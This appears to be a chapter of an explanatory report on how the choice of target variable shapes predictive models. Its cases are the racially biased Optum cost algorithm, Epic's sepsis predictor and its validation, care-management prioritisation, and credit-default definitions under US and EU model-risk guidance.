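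The researchers and the company then tried a new target, an index that combined health with cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The number of excess chronic conditions fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. This result is encouraging but slightly overstates the improvement, because chronic conditions were used to measure the excess and were apparently also the main health component of the new target. As the table shows, a model tends to do best on whatever it was trained to predict. Blood tests would have been a stricter check. The index also requires somebody to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health.

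The paper didn't name the product, but New York regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On October 25, 2019, the heads of the state's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to investigate immediately and either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They also noted that New York law bars insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review, in *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, described the letter as the first step of an investigation.

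UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the regulators were asking whether hospitals should use predicted cost to decide who needs care, which a calibration check on cost doesn't address.

We don't know how the investigation ended or whether hospitals ever received the new index. In 2019 the researchers said they were working with the manufacturer without pay and aimed to include the improvements in a future version. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) presented the model trained on chronic conditions as a candidate and did not report what the manufacturer had released. The 84% therefore comes from a trial of the index, whose effect on patients' care is unknown.

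Tools that predict cost remained common. In January 2024, *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* stated that outreach programs in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, typically relied on models trained to predict high costs. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) still describes scores for future cost, emergency visits or hospital use as the usual method.

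Cost can be a questionable target even when a payer wants to predict cost. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, pays private health plans according to what it expects each member to cost. If doctors and hospitals have spent too little on some group, a formula trained on that spending will keep Medicare's payments to plans for that group low. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposes adjusting the spending figures that the formula is trained to predict. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that the underlying study found such changes could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system.

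### How another team can make the comparison

The *Playbook* grew out of the researchers' work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. It mainly covers algorithms already in use, but a team can follow most of the same steps before choosing a target:

1. Ask what decision the score will inform, then write down what an ideal model would predict. In the *Playbook*'s running example, the head of a hospital team calls its software a "risk engine" and doesn't know which variable it predicts. The answer turns up in the developer's promotional material.
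2. Find several measures of that ideal in the records, with help from people who do the work. For one emergency department, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. Doctors and data scientists then turned the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes that they could look up.
3. Choose the groups to compare. These might be racial groups, rural patients or people who don't speak English. If the records lack race, the team can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though such estimates are more reliable for groups than for individuals.
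4. Train one model for each candidate target, and keep the inputs, patients and training method the same.
5. For each model, sort patients into bins by score and plot the average of an ideal measure in each bin, with a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, patients with equal scores have unequal needs. Repeat the plot with the other measures.
6. Compare the people whom each model selects at the cut-off that staff will actually use.
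7. If no target is good enough, collect better data or do without the model.

The decision also determines which errors matter most. In an emergency department, briefly examining a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, while missing a heart attack can be fatal, so the *Playbook* recommends paying particular attention to missed cases in that setting. A care-management program has a fixed number of places, so every patient it enrolls unnecessarily takes a place from someone who needed it.

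Writing down the ideal target next to the actual one can expose a problem before anyone trains a model. For example, a clinic wants to predict which patients will choose not to come, but its records of missed appointments also include patients whose bus never arrived. If the clinic double-books the patients with high predicted risk of missing an appointment, those with the worst transport will end up with the most crowded appointments.

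Some organizations can't complete every step. A hospital that buys a finished model, such as the sepsis predictor from the health-records company Epic, may be able to draw the plots but not retrain the model. The *Playbook* also recommends that a senior executive oversee an inventory of algorithms and regular audits, because a target that fits at launch may not fit later.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) offers a quicker screen called AEquity, which estimates how many records a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates for two groups with the same label differ widely, the label may mean something different in each. The researchers tried it on the care-management case with only 1,024 patients. The estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when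 the label was high total cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the label was a high number of chronic conditions. The screen could save a team time, but it doesn't replace a measure of the goal, because a label that was equally bad for both groups would pass.

### Diagnoses also depend on access to care

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because doctors leave more illness undiagnosed in patients who struggle to get care. The *Playbook* by Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledges this and makes the same point about blood pressure, which nobody measures in patients who don't come in for care. It claims that these measures are still much less biased than cost.

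Missed diagnoses are a bigger problem for the new target than for the audit. If doctors miss more illness among Black patients than among White patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions versus 3.8, and the audit understates the problem. But a model trained on the same diagnoses will overlook people whose illnesses were never recorded. A team might therefore reasonably use diagnoses to show that a cost model is biased and still hesitate to make them the only target. A simple count of diagnoses also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure.

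The *Playbook* recommends using as many measures as possible. This works best when the measures go wrong for different reasons. For example, a blood sugar result doesn't depend on how a doctor fills in a form, though someone does have to order the test.

One of the researchers' partners tried to close that last gap when it wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to people with poorly controlled diabetes. The common approach is to train a model on all patients and treat those without a test result as if their blood sugar were normal. The partner instead trained its model only on patients with a result, then used it to score everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to the highest-scoring patients whose doctors had never tested them. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of color and people in lower-income neighborhoods.

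A model trained on tested patients may be wrong about untested ones. The celiac disease team in the previous section had no workaround for this problem, but the partner can use home kits to check the model on untested patients.

### The sickest patients may not benefit most

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients whom the program will help most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals want to enroll these patients and assume that they are the ones with the greatest needs. Sheth and colleagues give counterexamples. A comatose patient on a ventilator will have very high bills, but a care coordinator can do little for them yet. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose insurer has refused a prescription, may have modest bills and gain a lot from one well-timed call.

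In the notation of the previous section, let Y(0) be the number of emergency visits a patient would make without the program, and Y(1) the number with it. Ranking by need uses E[Y(0) | X], while ranking by benefit uses E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Suppose one patient would average 6 visits without the program and 5.5 with it, and another would average 2 without it and 0.5 with it. Ranking by need puts the first patient ahead, although enrolling the second would prevent three times as many visits.

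Sheth and colleagues compared two targets in 2024 among 9,266 adults on Medicaid in Washington State, all in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics continued to rank these patients by risk, while another switched to ranking them by how many visits the program was likely to prevent. The outreach staff didn't know which method had produced their lists. Only about a fifth of the patients in the top third of one ranking were in the top third of the other. Ranking by preventable visits favored people with newer diagnoses, fewer illnesses and more trouble with insurance or medication.

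The clinics that switched had 92 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the researchers expected without the switch. This fall of about half is a very large effect for reordering a list. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, and all but one of the researchers worked for Waymark, the company that ran the program and developed the ranking. About 31% of patients took part, and they had 208 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, which accounts for only about 64 of the 92. The rest of the fall seems to have occurred among people who never met the staff, so some other difference between the clinics may explain part of the result.

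Ranking by benefit also requires choosing a target. In this study, benefit meant fewer emergency visits and hospital stays, and the savings from these paid for the program. If the staff helped a patient out of depression but the patient's hospital visits didn't change, that would count as no benefit.

The wider evidence favors ranking people by benefit in principle, but is less clear about doing so in practice. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that ranking by risk usually does more good than choosing people at random. In simulations with accurate estimates of benefit, ranking by benefit did even better, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk. But real data sets often contain too little information to produce accurate estimates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in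 Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody can check these estimates against past records, because the records show what happened to each person either with the program or without it, but not both.

Many people also think a hospital has a moral reason to help its sickest patients first, even if helping others would prevent more visits. Whether to put need first is a question about the goal, so comparing models can't settle it. The team should ask whoever sets the goal to decide this before training starts.

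If the hospital wants to choose patients by need, it can start with several measures of illness and the comparison above. If it wants to choose them by benefit, it first has to learn whom the program helps, ideally by offering some places at random, which means passing over some sicker patients. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024) calculates the best available trade-offs, so policymakers can see how much help for people in need they would give up to learn more about who benefits.

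## Buying a model whose vendor chose the target

A hospital that buys a predictive model gets the vendor's target variable with it. In 2018 the health-records company Epic released a model that estimates which patients will develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on vital signs, lab results and other records. Epic chose what the score predicts, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert.

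Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, which was part of Epic's records platform. For many of them, approving the model probably meant deciding whether to switch on a feature of software they already had.

### Predicting a bill for sepsis

To label past patients, Epic's developers had to decide who had sepsis and when it began. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they counted patients as having sepsis if their hospital bills listed it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The bills alone couldn't have supplied the onset time because, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, hospitals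 finalize diagnostic codes only after the patient has gone home.

Clinical definitions rely more on the patient's condition. The definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, for example, is based on two signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast heart rate, together with a failing organ. If a patient meets these criteria at noon and the doctor notices at six, Epic's label would put the onset at six. If nobody notices, the bill may not mention sepsis, and the model learns to miss similar patients, as in the first section's example of undiagnosed diabetes. Yet an alert would help those patients most. Andrew Wong, a physician at the University of Michigan, told MedCity News, in *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), that the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis".

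The model's inputs added to the problem. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model's 50 variables included medication orders. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score and trigger an alert about something the doctor is already treating. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

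### The test at Michigan

In June 2021, Wong, his colleague Karandeep Singh and others published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the developer's data, in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. This definition also used diagnosis codes, but only alongside measured signs. By this standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

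The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time. Epic's documents and work with other health systems had put the figure between 0.76 and 0.83. Fierce Healthcare reports that at Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. A physician in San Francisco described a patient with lung disease whose breathlessness and fast heart rate kept setting off the alert.

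Even the correct alerts were often for patients whose doctors needed no reminder. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, but in 660 of these the patient got antibiotics on time. That leaves 183 cases, or 7% of all the sepsis cases, in which an alert might have changed the treatment.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. But a higher threshold would have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study at UCHealth in Colorado, where the model was more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score. That is a good reason for UCHealth to prefer the model, but it doesn't explain the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures.

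Singh told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, and that the two sides differed over "the onset and timing of sepsis". Cull and colleagues later defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, which fits this explanation. They studied different patients, though, so the definition may not account for the whole difference. Pooled results from elsewhere were closer to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 cases and arrived at an AUC of 0.65.

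A model with a poor target can still help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to usual sepsis care, either alone or with the model's warnings shown to staff. Epic's nursing director told Siwicki that patients whose staff saw the warnings received antibiotics almost an hour sooner and had shorter stays. MetroHealth had first validated the model and set up a team of doctors and pharmacists to respond to the warnings. A hospital without such a team might not see the same benefit.

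### Alerts after doctors had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

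| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the model could not usefully rank patients before their doctors had begun to act. Some of the fall has other causes. An earlier cut-off gives the model fewer test results, and doctors may order a blood culture long before they are confident of the diagnosis. Still, a hospital that saw only the first row would think it was buying an excellent early-warning model.

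### What Epic changed in 2022

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The study therefore can't have prompted the work, though it may have influenced the result.

The new target was Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed its first model, and that doctors from leading health care organizations had helped it decide to switch. An expert group published Sepsis-3 in February 2016, about two years before the first model's release, so Epic could have reconsidered its target before hospitals started using the model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on company documents, reported that Epic also now recommended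 training the model on each hospital's own data before use and had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

Sepsis-3 still depends on what doctors do. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated it from hospital records. A patient must have a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period, plus a rise of two or more points on a scale of organ dysfunction at around the same time. A patient whom nobody treats for infection therefore still counts as not having sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, also found that the onset time under Sepsis-3 differs from the time at which clinicians would start treatment.

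### How well the revised model works

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the researchers defined sepsis much the same way Epic had when training it.

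False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60% required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap, and the researchers had to leave them out.

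Staff at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, ran the model for more than five months without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares those scores with three definitions of sepsis across 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
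|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research; the new model's target | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

More than twice as many patients have sepsis under one definition as under another. Many of the model's "correct" alerts would not help a hospital improve its SEP-1 record, because they are for patients who don't count toward it. The model did reasonably well on all three definitions, which suggests that its improvement doesn't come only from being tested on its own target.

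Epic's figures were also closer to a hospital system's results this time. The company had reported an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 for the new version, and the AUC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89. Both figures used the Sepsis-3 definition. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new target, because Epic also changed the type of model, the inputs and the training data. Local training was probably not essential, since Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 without it at three hospitals near Boston.

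That figure comes from the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of every score, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, lowered the AUC to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later, useful one.

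None of these studies tested whether the revised model saves lives. In August 2025, three years after the release, Epic counted 95 organizations using the new version and more than 100 still using the old one.

### Who signs off and what they can find out

Practice varies, and the documented examples come mostly from large teaching hospitals. At Michigan Medicine, the hospital operations committee chose the alert threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Singh chaired the hospital's committee on machine learning and became curious about vendors' secrecy. Singh, who questioned the target, therefore had both a formal oversight role and the skills to run a study. Many hospitals have nobody with both, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly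 start using sepsis tools without validating them.

Epic objected to the suggestion that its model was secret. It said administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers could read about its accuracy and training on a company website. The information about training matters more, because a committee could study every coefficient in the formula (f in the first section's notation) without learning that Y was a bill for sepsis. Michigan's researchers found out how Epic had defined sepsis, so a determined customer could too. A hospital still choosing between vendors may find it harder, since Epic offered this material to existing customers.

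A committee can split the approval into two questions. Clinicians can judge whether the vendor's definition matches the patients they want to hear about, and analysts can judge how well the model finds patients who meet that definition. If the committee sees only an AUC, it can answer only the second question.

### What US rules require vendors to disclose

The federal office that certifies health-records software, ASTP/ONC, introduced disclosure requirements for predictive tools in its HTI-1 rule. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers don't have to include such tools in certified software, but those who do must give users enough information to judge whether the tools are fair, valid and safe. The requirement covers tools the developer supplies as part of the certified software, so it may not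 cover one a hospital buys separately.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a deadline of December 31, 2024, and lists items such as the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. The definition of the training outcome isn't a separate item. A vendor could give the output as "risk of sepsis" and the intended use as "early detection", and a reader would not learn that the model predicts billed cases unless the vendor described the training data carefully enough to reveal it.

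This requirement may be removed, because the office has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, that would end what it calls the AI "model card" requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. In August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described the removal as a proposal. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* says it would apply from the effective date of the final rule, so a buyer should check whether the rule is final before relying on the cards.

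A separate rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applied it to tools that support decisions about patient care. As issued, the regulation requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It doesn't require vendors to disclose the target. The medical-cost algorithm didn't use race as an input, so a search of its inputs would have missed its racial bias, which came from its target. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but the hospital would have to discover the bias first.

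### What a buyer can ask for

Neither rule guarantees that a hospital will learn what the model's target is, so the hospital has to ask for that information in the contract. It has the most leverage before signing, and a large hospital group has more leverage than a rural clinic that already keeps all its records in one vendor's software. Five requests follow from the Epic case, though a vendor or a busy hospital could reasonably object to each.

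- The exact outcome definition. The hospital should get the codes, tests and time limits that made a past patient count as a case, and the event that marked the onset. A vendor may regard these as trade secrets, and the list may be too long for a committee to read. But the definition alone would not allow a competitor to copy the model, and a one-page summary would have been enough to reveal the use of bills.
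- The date and source of the labels. Epic built its first model on data from three health care organizations that it didn't name, so buyers couldn't judge how closely those patients or billing habits resembled their own. The organizations may have insisted on anonymity. In that case the vendor can still state the years, the type of hospital and how the data recorded the outcome.
- Results on an outcome that the hospital chooses. Mass General Brigham's silent trial shows how to get them. It also shows the cost, because the group trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and then collected months of scores. A small hospital may have too few cases to learn much. The group's two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them under Sepsis-3 and 19 under SEP-1. Such hospitals could pool their results, although patients may also lose out while a useful tool waits for approval.
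- The right to hear about changes. A new target can make an old threshold meaningless, so the hospital needs notice before the vendor changes the outcome definition, the inputs or the training data. If the vendor has to announce every small repair, though, staff will stop reading the notices, and urgent fixes may take longer. The contract can require advance notice for a new target and a periodic summary for everything else.
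- The right to publish. The Michigan researchers complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", and their own paper let other hospitals see a result that Epic's documents didn't contain. Vendors worry that a customer will test a model badly and damage its reputation, and Epic did argue that Michigan had skipped a necessary step. A month to review a draft and respond would address much of this concern, provided the vendor can't block publication.

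## Defining default and approving the definition in lending

A lender that buys credit scores, much like a hospital that buys a sepsis model, relies on someone else's choice of what to predict. The lender wants to know who is creditworthy. Credit reports don't record that, but they do record how late people were with their payments. The industry calls the rule that turns those records into labels a good-bad definition. Open Risk Manual's *Good-Bad Definition* treats it as an important design decision, because creditworthiness is a spectrum and borrowers can fail to pay in many ways.

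### From "creditworthy" to a label

The developer first picks how many days past due counts as default. A borrower who misses a payment due on March 1 and never catches up is 30 days past due on March 31 and 90 days past due on May 30. The developer also sets the performance window, the period after scoring in which lateness counts. With a 24-month window, a borrower who first falls 90 days behind in month 27 gets the same label as one who never misses a payment.

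Developers commonly exclude from the data accounts that fraudsters opened and accounts too new or too little used to judge. Rejected applicants can't be labeled because they have no repayment record. Many developers also set aside an indeterminate group, such as borrowers who were 60 days late at worst, and train the model only on clear cases. This makes the labels cleaner, but testing only on clear cases makes the model look better than it is, because the lender will also have to score borderline applicants. CarCorp similarly needed an answer for people with credit scores near 500.

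Whether an account counts as late also depends on what the lender does. If a bank agrees to let a customer skip three payments, the account may never count as late. Epic's first sepsis label had a similar weakness because the recorded onset depended on when a clinician intervened.

Most general-purpose credit scores share one definition. In VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), John Ulzheimer explains that scores based on credit bureau data predict whether a person will go 90 or more days past due on any obligation within 24 months. *Credit Scores* (2024), which analyzes the credit files of a million US households, gives the same definition. In symbols,

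Y = 1 if D ≥ 90, and Y = 0 otherwise,

where D is the most days by which the person was late on any debt in the 24 months after the score. Ulzheimer notes that people often think the score measures something else, such as whether they can afford the loan. It may still help to predict other outcomes, such as bankruptcy, but the developers didn't tune it for them.

Because the definition covers "any obligation", a borrower who stops paying a store card but keeps up the mortgage counts as bad, even though the mortgage lender loses nothing. Employers who use credit scores to screen job applicants are even further from the scores' original purpose.

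### Who sets the definition

Companies such as VantageScore and FICO set the definition of default for the scores they sell. A lender that builds its own model can choose a different definition. Regulators set the definition for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, because a bank with a lenient definition would report fewer defaults and could hold less capital.

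In the European Union, a borrower is in default when a material debt is more than 90 days past due, or when the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full unless it takes steps such as seizing collateral. The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU bank supervisors, published guidelines on this definition in 2016, and they have applied since January 1, 2021. Under the guidelines, some borrowers who are not late also count as in default, such as those in financial difficulty whose bank has cut the value of their debt by more than 1%, so a bank can't avoid recording a default just by rewriting the loan. In July 2025 the authority opened a consultation on amendments that would keep this 1% limit.

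### What a 30-day label gains and loses

Suppose a lender follows 10,000 new accounts for two years. Of these, 800 become at least 30 days late, 300 of those reach 60 days, and 200 reach 90.

| Label | Accounts marked bad | Marked bad but never 90 days late | Soonest a missed payment can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late | 800 | 600 | After 30 days |
| 60 days late | 300 | 100 | After 60 days |
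| 90 days late | 200 | 0 | After 90 days |

The 30-day label gives the model four times as many bad accounts to learn from as the 90-day label. The random error in the estimated bad rate is about 3% of that rate with 800 bad accounts and 7% with 200. The first bad labels also arrive two months sooner, which helps a lender that has just launched a product see whether its new customers are paying.

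Of the 800 accounts labeled bad at 30 days past due, 600 never reach 90 days. A model trained on the 30-day label will partly learn to identify people who forget due dates or whose payday falls a week later, and most of those people catch up. If the lender wants to avoid people who stop paying, three-quarters of the accounts it labels bad are mislabeled.

These mistakes can fall mostly on one group. Suppose half the customers earn a steady salary and the other half have irregular pay:

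| Group | Accounts | 30 days late | 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pay | 5,000 | 300 (6%) | 100 (2%) |
| Irregular pay | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 100 (2%) |

A well-calibrated model of the 30-day label will rate people with irregular pay as two-thirds riskier on average than people with regular pay, although both groups are equally likely to fall 90 days behind. This label-choice bias is easier to find in lending than in a hospital with undiagnosed patients, because the lender's files contain both the 30-day and 90-day labels.

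A longer window has a similar drawback to a higher number of days late. To train a model on a 24-month outcome, the lender needs people it could have scored at least two years ago, and the economy may have changed since. In *Credit Scores*, for example, the model that predicted defaults from the second quarter of 2008 learned from data for the second quarter of 2006. A lender can keep the more meaningful 90-day target and still watch 30-day lateness for early signs of trouble.

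### Predicting default or predicting profit

Most lenders avoid defaults because they want to make money, and the two goals can rank borrowers differently. For a one-year loan, ignoring funding and running costs,

expected profit = (1 − p) × interest − p × loss,

where p is the chance of default. Suppose two people each want to borrow $5,000 and a default would cost the lender $3,000. The first would pay 8% interest and has a 1% chance of default, so the expected profit is $366. The second would pay 20% and has a 6% chance of default, for an expected profit of $760. A model of default prefers the first borrower and a model of profit the second.

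Carlos Serrano-Cinca and Begoña Gutiérrez-Nieto compared default and profit as targets in 2016, using 40,901 peer-to-peer loans, which individual investors fund through an online platform. One of their models predicted default, and another predicted each loan's internal rate of return, the yearly yield after accounting for missed payments. The factors that predicted default differed from those that predicted profit, and an investor who picked loans by predicted return would have earned more than one who picked them by predicted default.

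This is good evidence that default is an imperfect proxy for profit when an investor takes the interest rate as given. A bank sets its own rates, which makes profit a less stable target. If it cuts the second borrower's rate from 20% to 12%, the old profit labels no longer apply, and the smaller payments may also make the borrower less likely to default. The bank also has to wait until the loan ends to learn its full profit, and decide how to divide its running costs among its loans.

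A profit model can also favor people who pay high rates because they don't know they could borrow for less. Anyone who objected to this would be objecting to the goal itself, as with the universities' discounts for wealthy applicants.

### Who approves the definition

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on approving bank models was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7. The OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks. The guidance doesn't discuss definitions of default, but it describes who should question a model before the bank uses it.

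The developer starts with a clear statement of the model's purpose and documents the choices that follow. The regulators wrote that "if data proxies are used," developers should carefully identify, justify and document them. The regulators may have been thinking mainly of borrowed data, such as another lender's loans, but a 30-day label that stands in for serious default also fits the description.

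The model owner, usually in the business unit that lends the money, is accountable for the model's use and performance and must make sure it is validated and approved. Validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result. They need the authority to challenge the developers and to take problems to senior managers. The bank can give individuals, a committee or both control over the model's use, including the power to restrict it or allow a temporary exception.

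The Federal Reserve and OCC call this process "effective challenge" and say that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. They warn against relying on the model's users for this challenge, because users are less likely to object to a result that benefits them. For instance, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of new loans has little reason to complain about a definition that marks few accounts as bad.

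In the invented example, a validator could ask why the developer chose 30 days, how many of the 800 accounts eventually cost the bank money, and how a 90-day label would affect the ranking. The guidance shows what regulators expected of banks, but not how often validators rejected a definition of default.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with a joint text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (Federal Reserve SR 26-2; OCC Bulletin 2026-13). It keeps the main stages of validation but is much shorter and less specific.

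| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for all model choices; comparison with alternative approaches; justification of data proxies | Assessment of key choices and assumptions; a review of the theory for some models, and benchmarking or interpretability measures for others |
| Outcomes analysis | A range of tests, including back-testing over the model's performance window; early-warning measures; old and revised models tested side by side | Comparison with real outcomes, in whatever form suits the model; back-testing is one option |
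| Vendor models | Vendor must supply evidence, test results and limitations; bank checks results on its own customers and plans for losing the vendor | Bank develops an understanding of the design, data and performance, and monitors results |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |

A validator is most likely to question the target when reviewing conceptual soundness. The new text still calls for a clear statement of purpose and critical analysis of key choices, which would include the label. But it has no sentence about justifying data proxies, and it now says only that testing "may include" comparing alternatives. A validator who wants to see a 90-day model alongside the 30-day one therefore has less guidance to cite.

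Outcomes analysis is less likely to expose a poor target under either version. If the 30-day model predicts that 8% of accounts will be late and 8% are, the bank may conclude that the model works well. But both texts tie the analysis to the model's business use, so a validator could reasonably ask whether those late accounts led to losses. When a bank changes its target, it has to decide which outcome it cares about before it can use the side-by-side test in the 2011 guidance to choose between the old and new models, because a new 90-day model might do worse than the old one at predicting 30-day lateness.

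The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor model's code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness and whether it is fit for purpose. The 2011 version of the guidance also told banks to require developmental evidence from the vendor, which gave their buyers a useful argument in negotiations.

The bigger change may be in how examiners use the guidance. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law. The new version sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

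There is a reasonable case for a looser approach. Davis Polk reports that the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive, and a yearly review of a stable, minor model may take validators' time away from more important ones. But validators often have to delay a product that their colleagues want to launch, and warning that an examiner would object now carries less weight than it once did.

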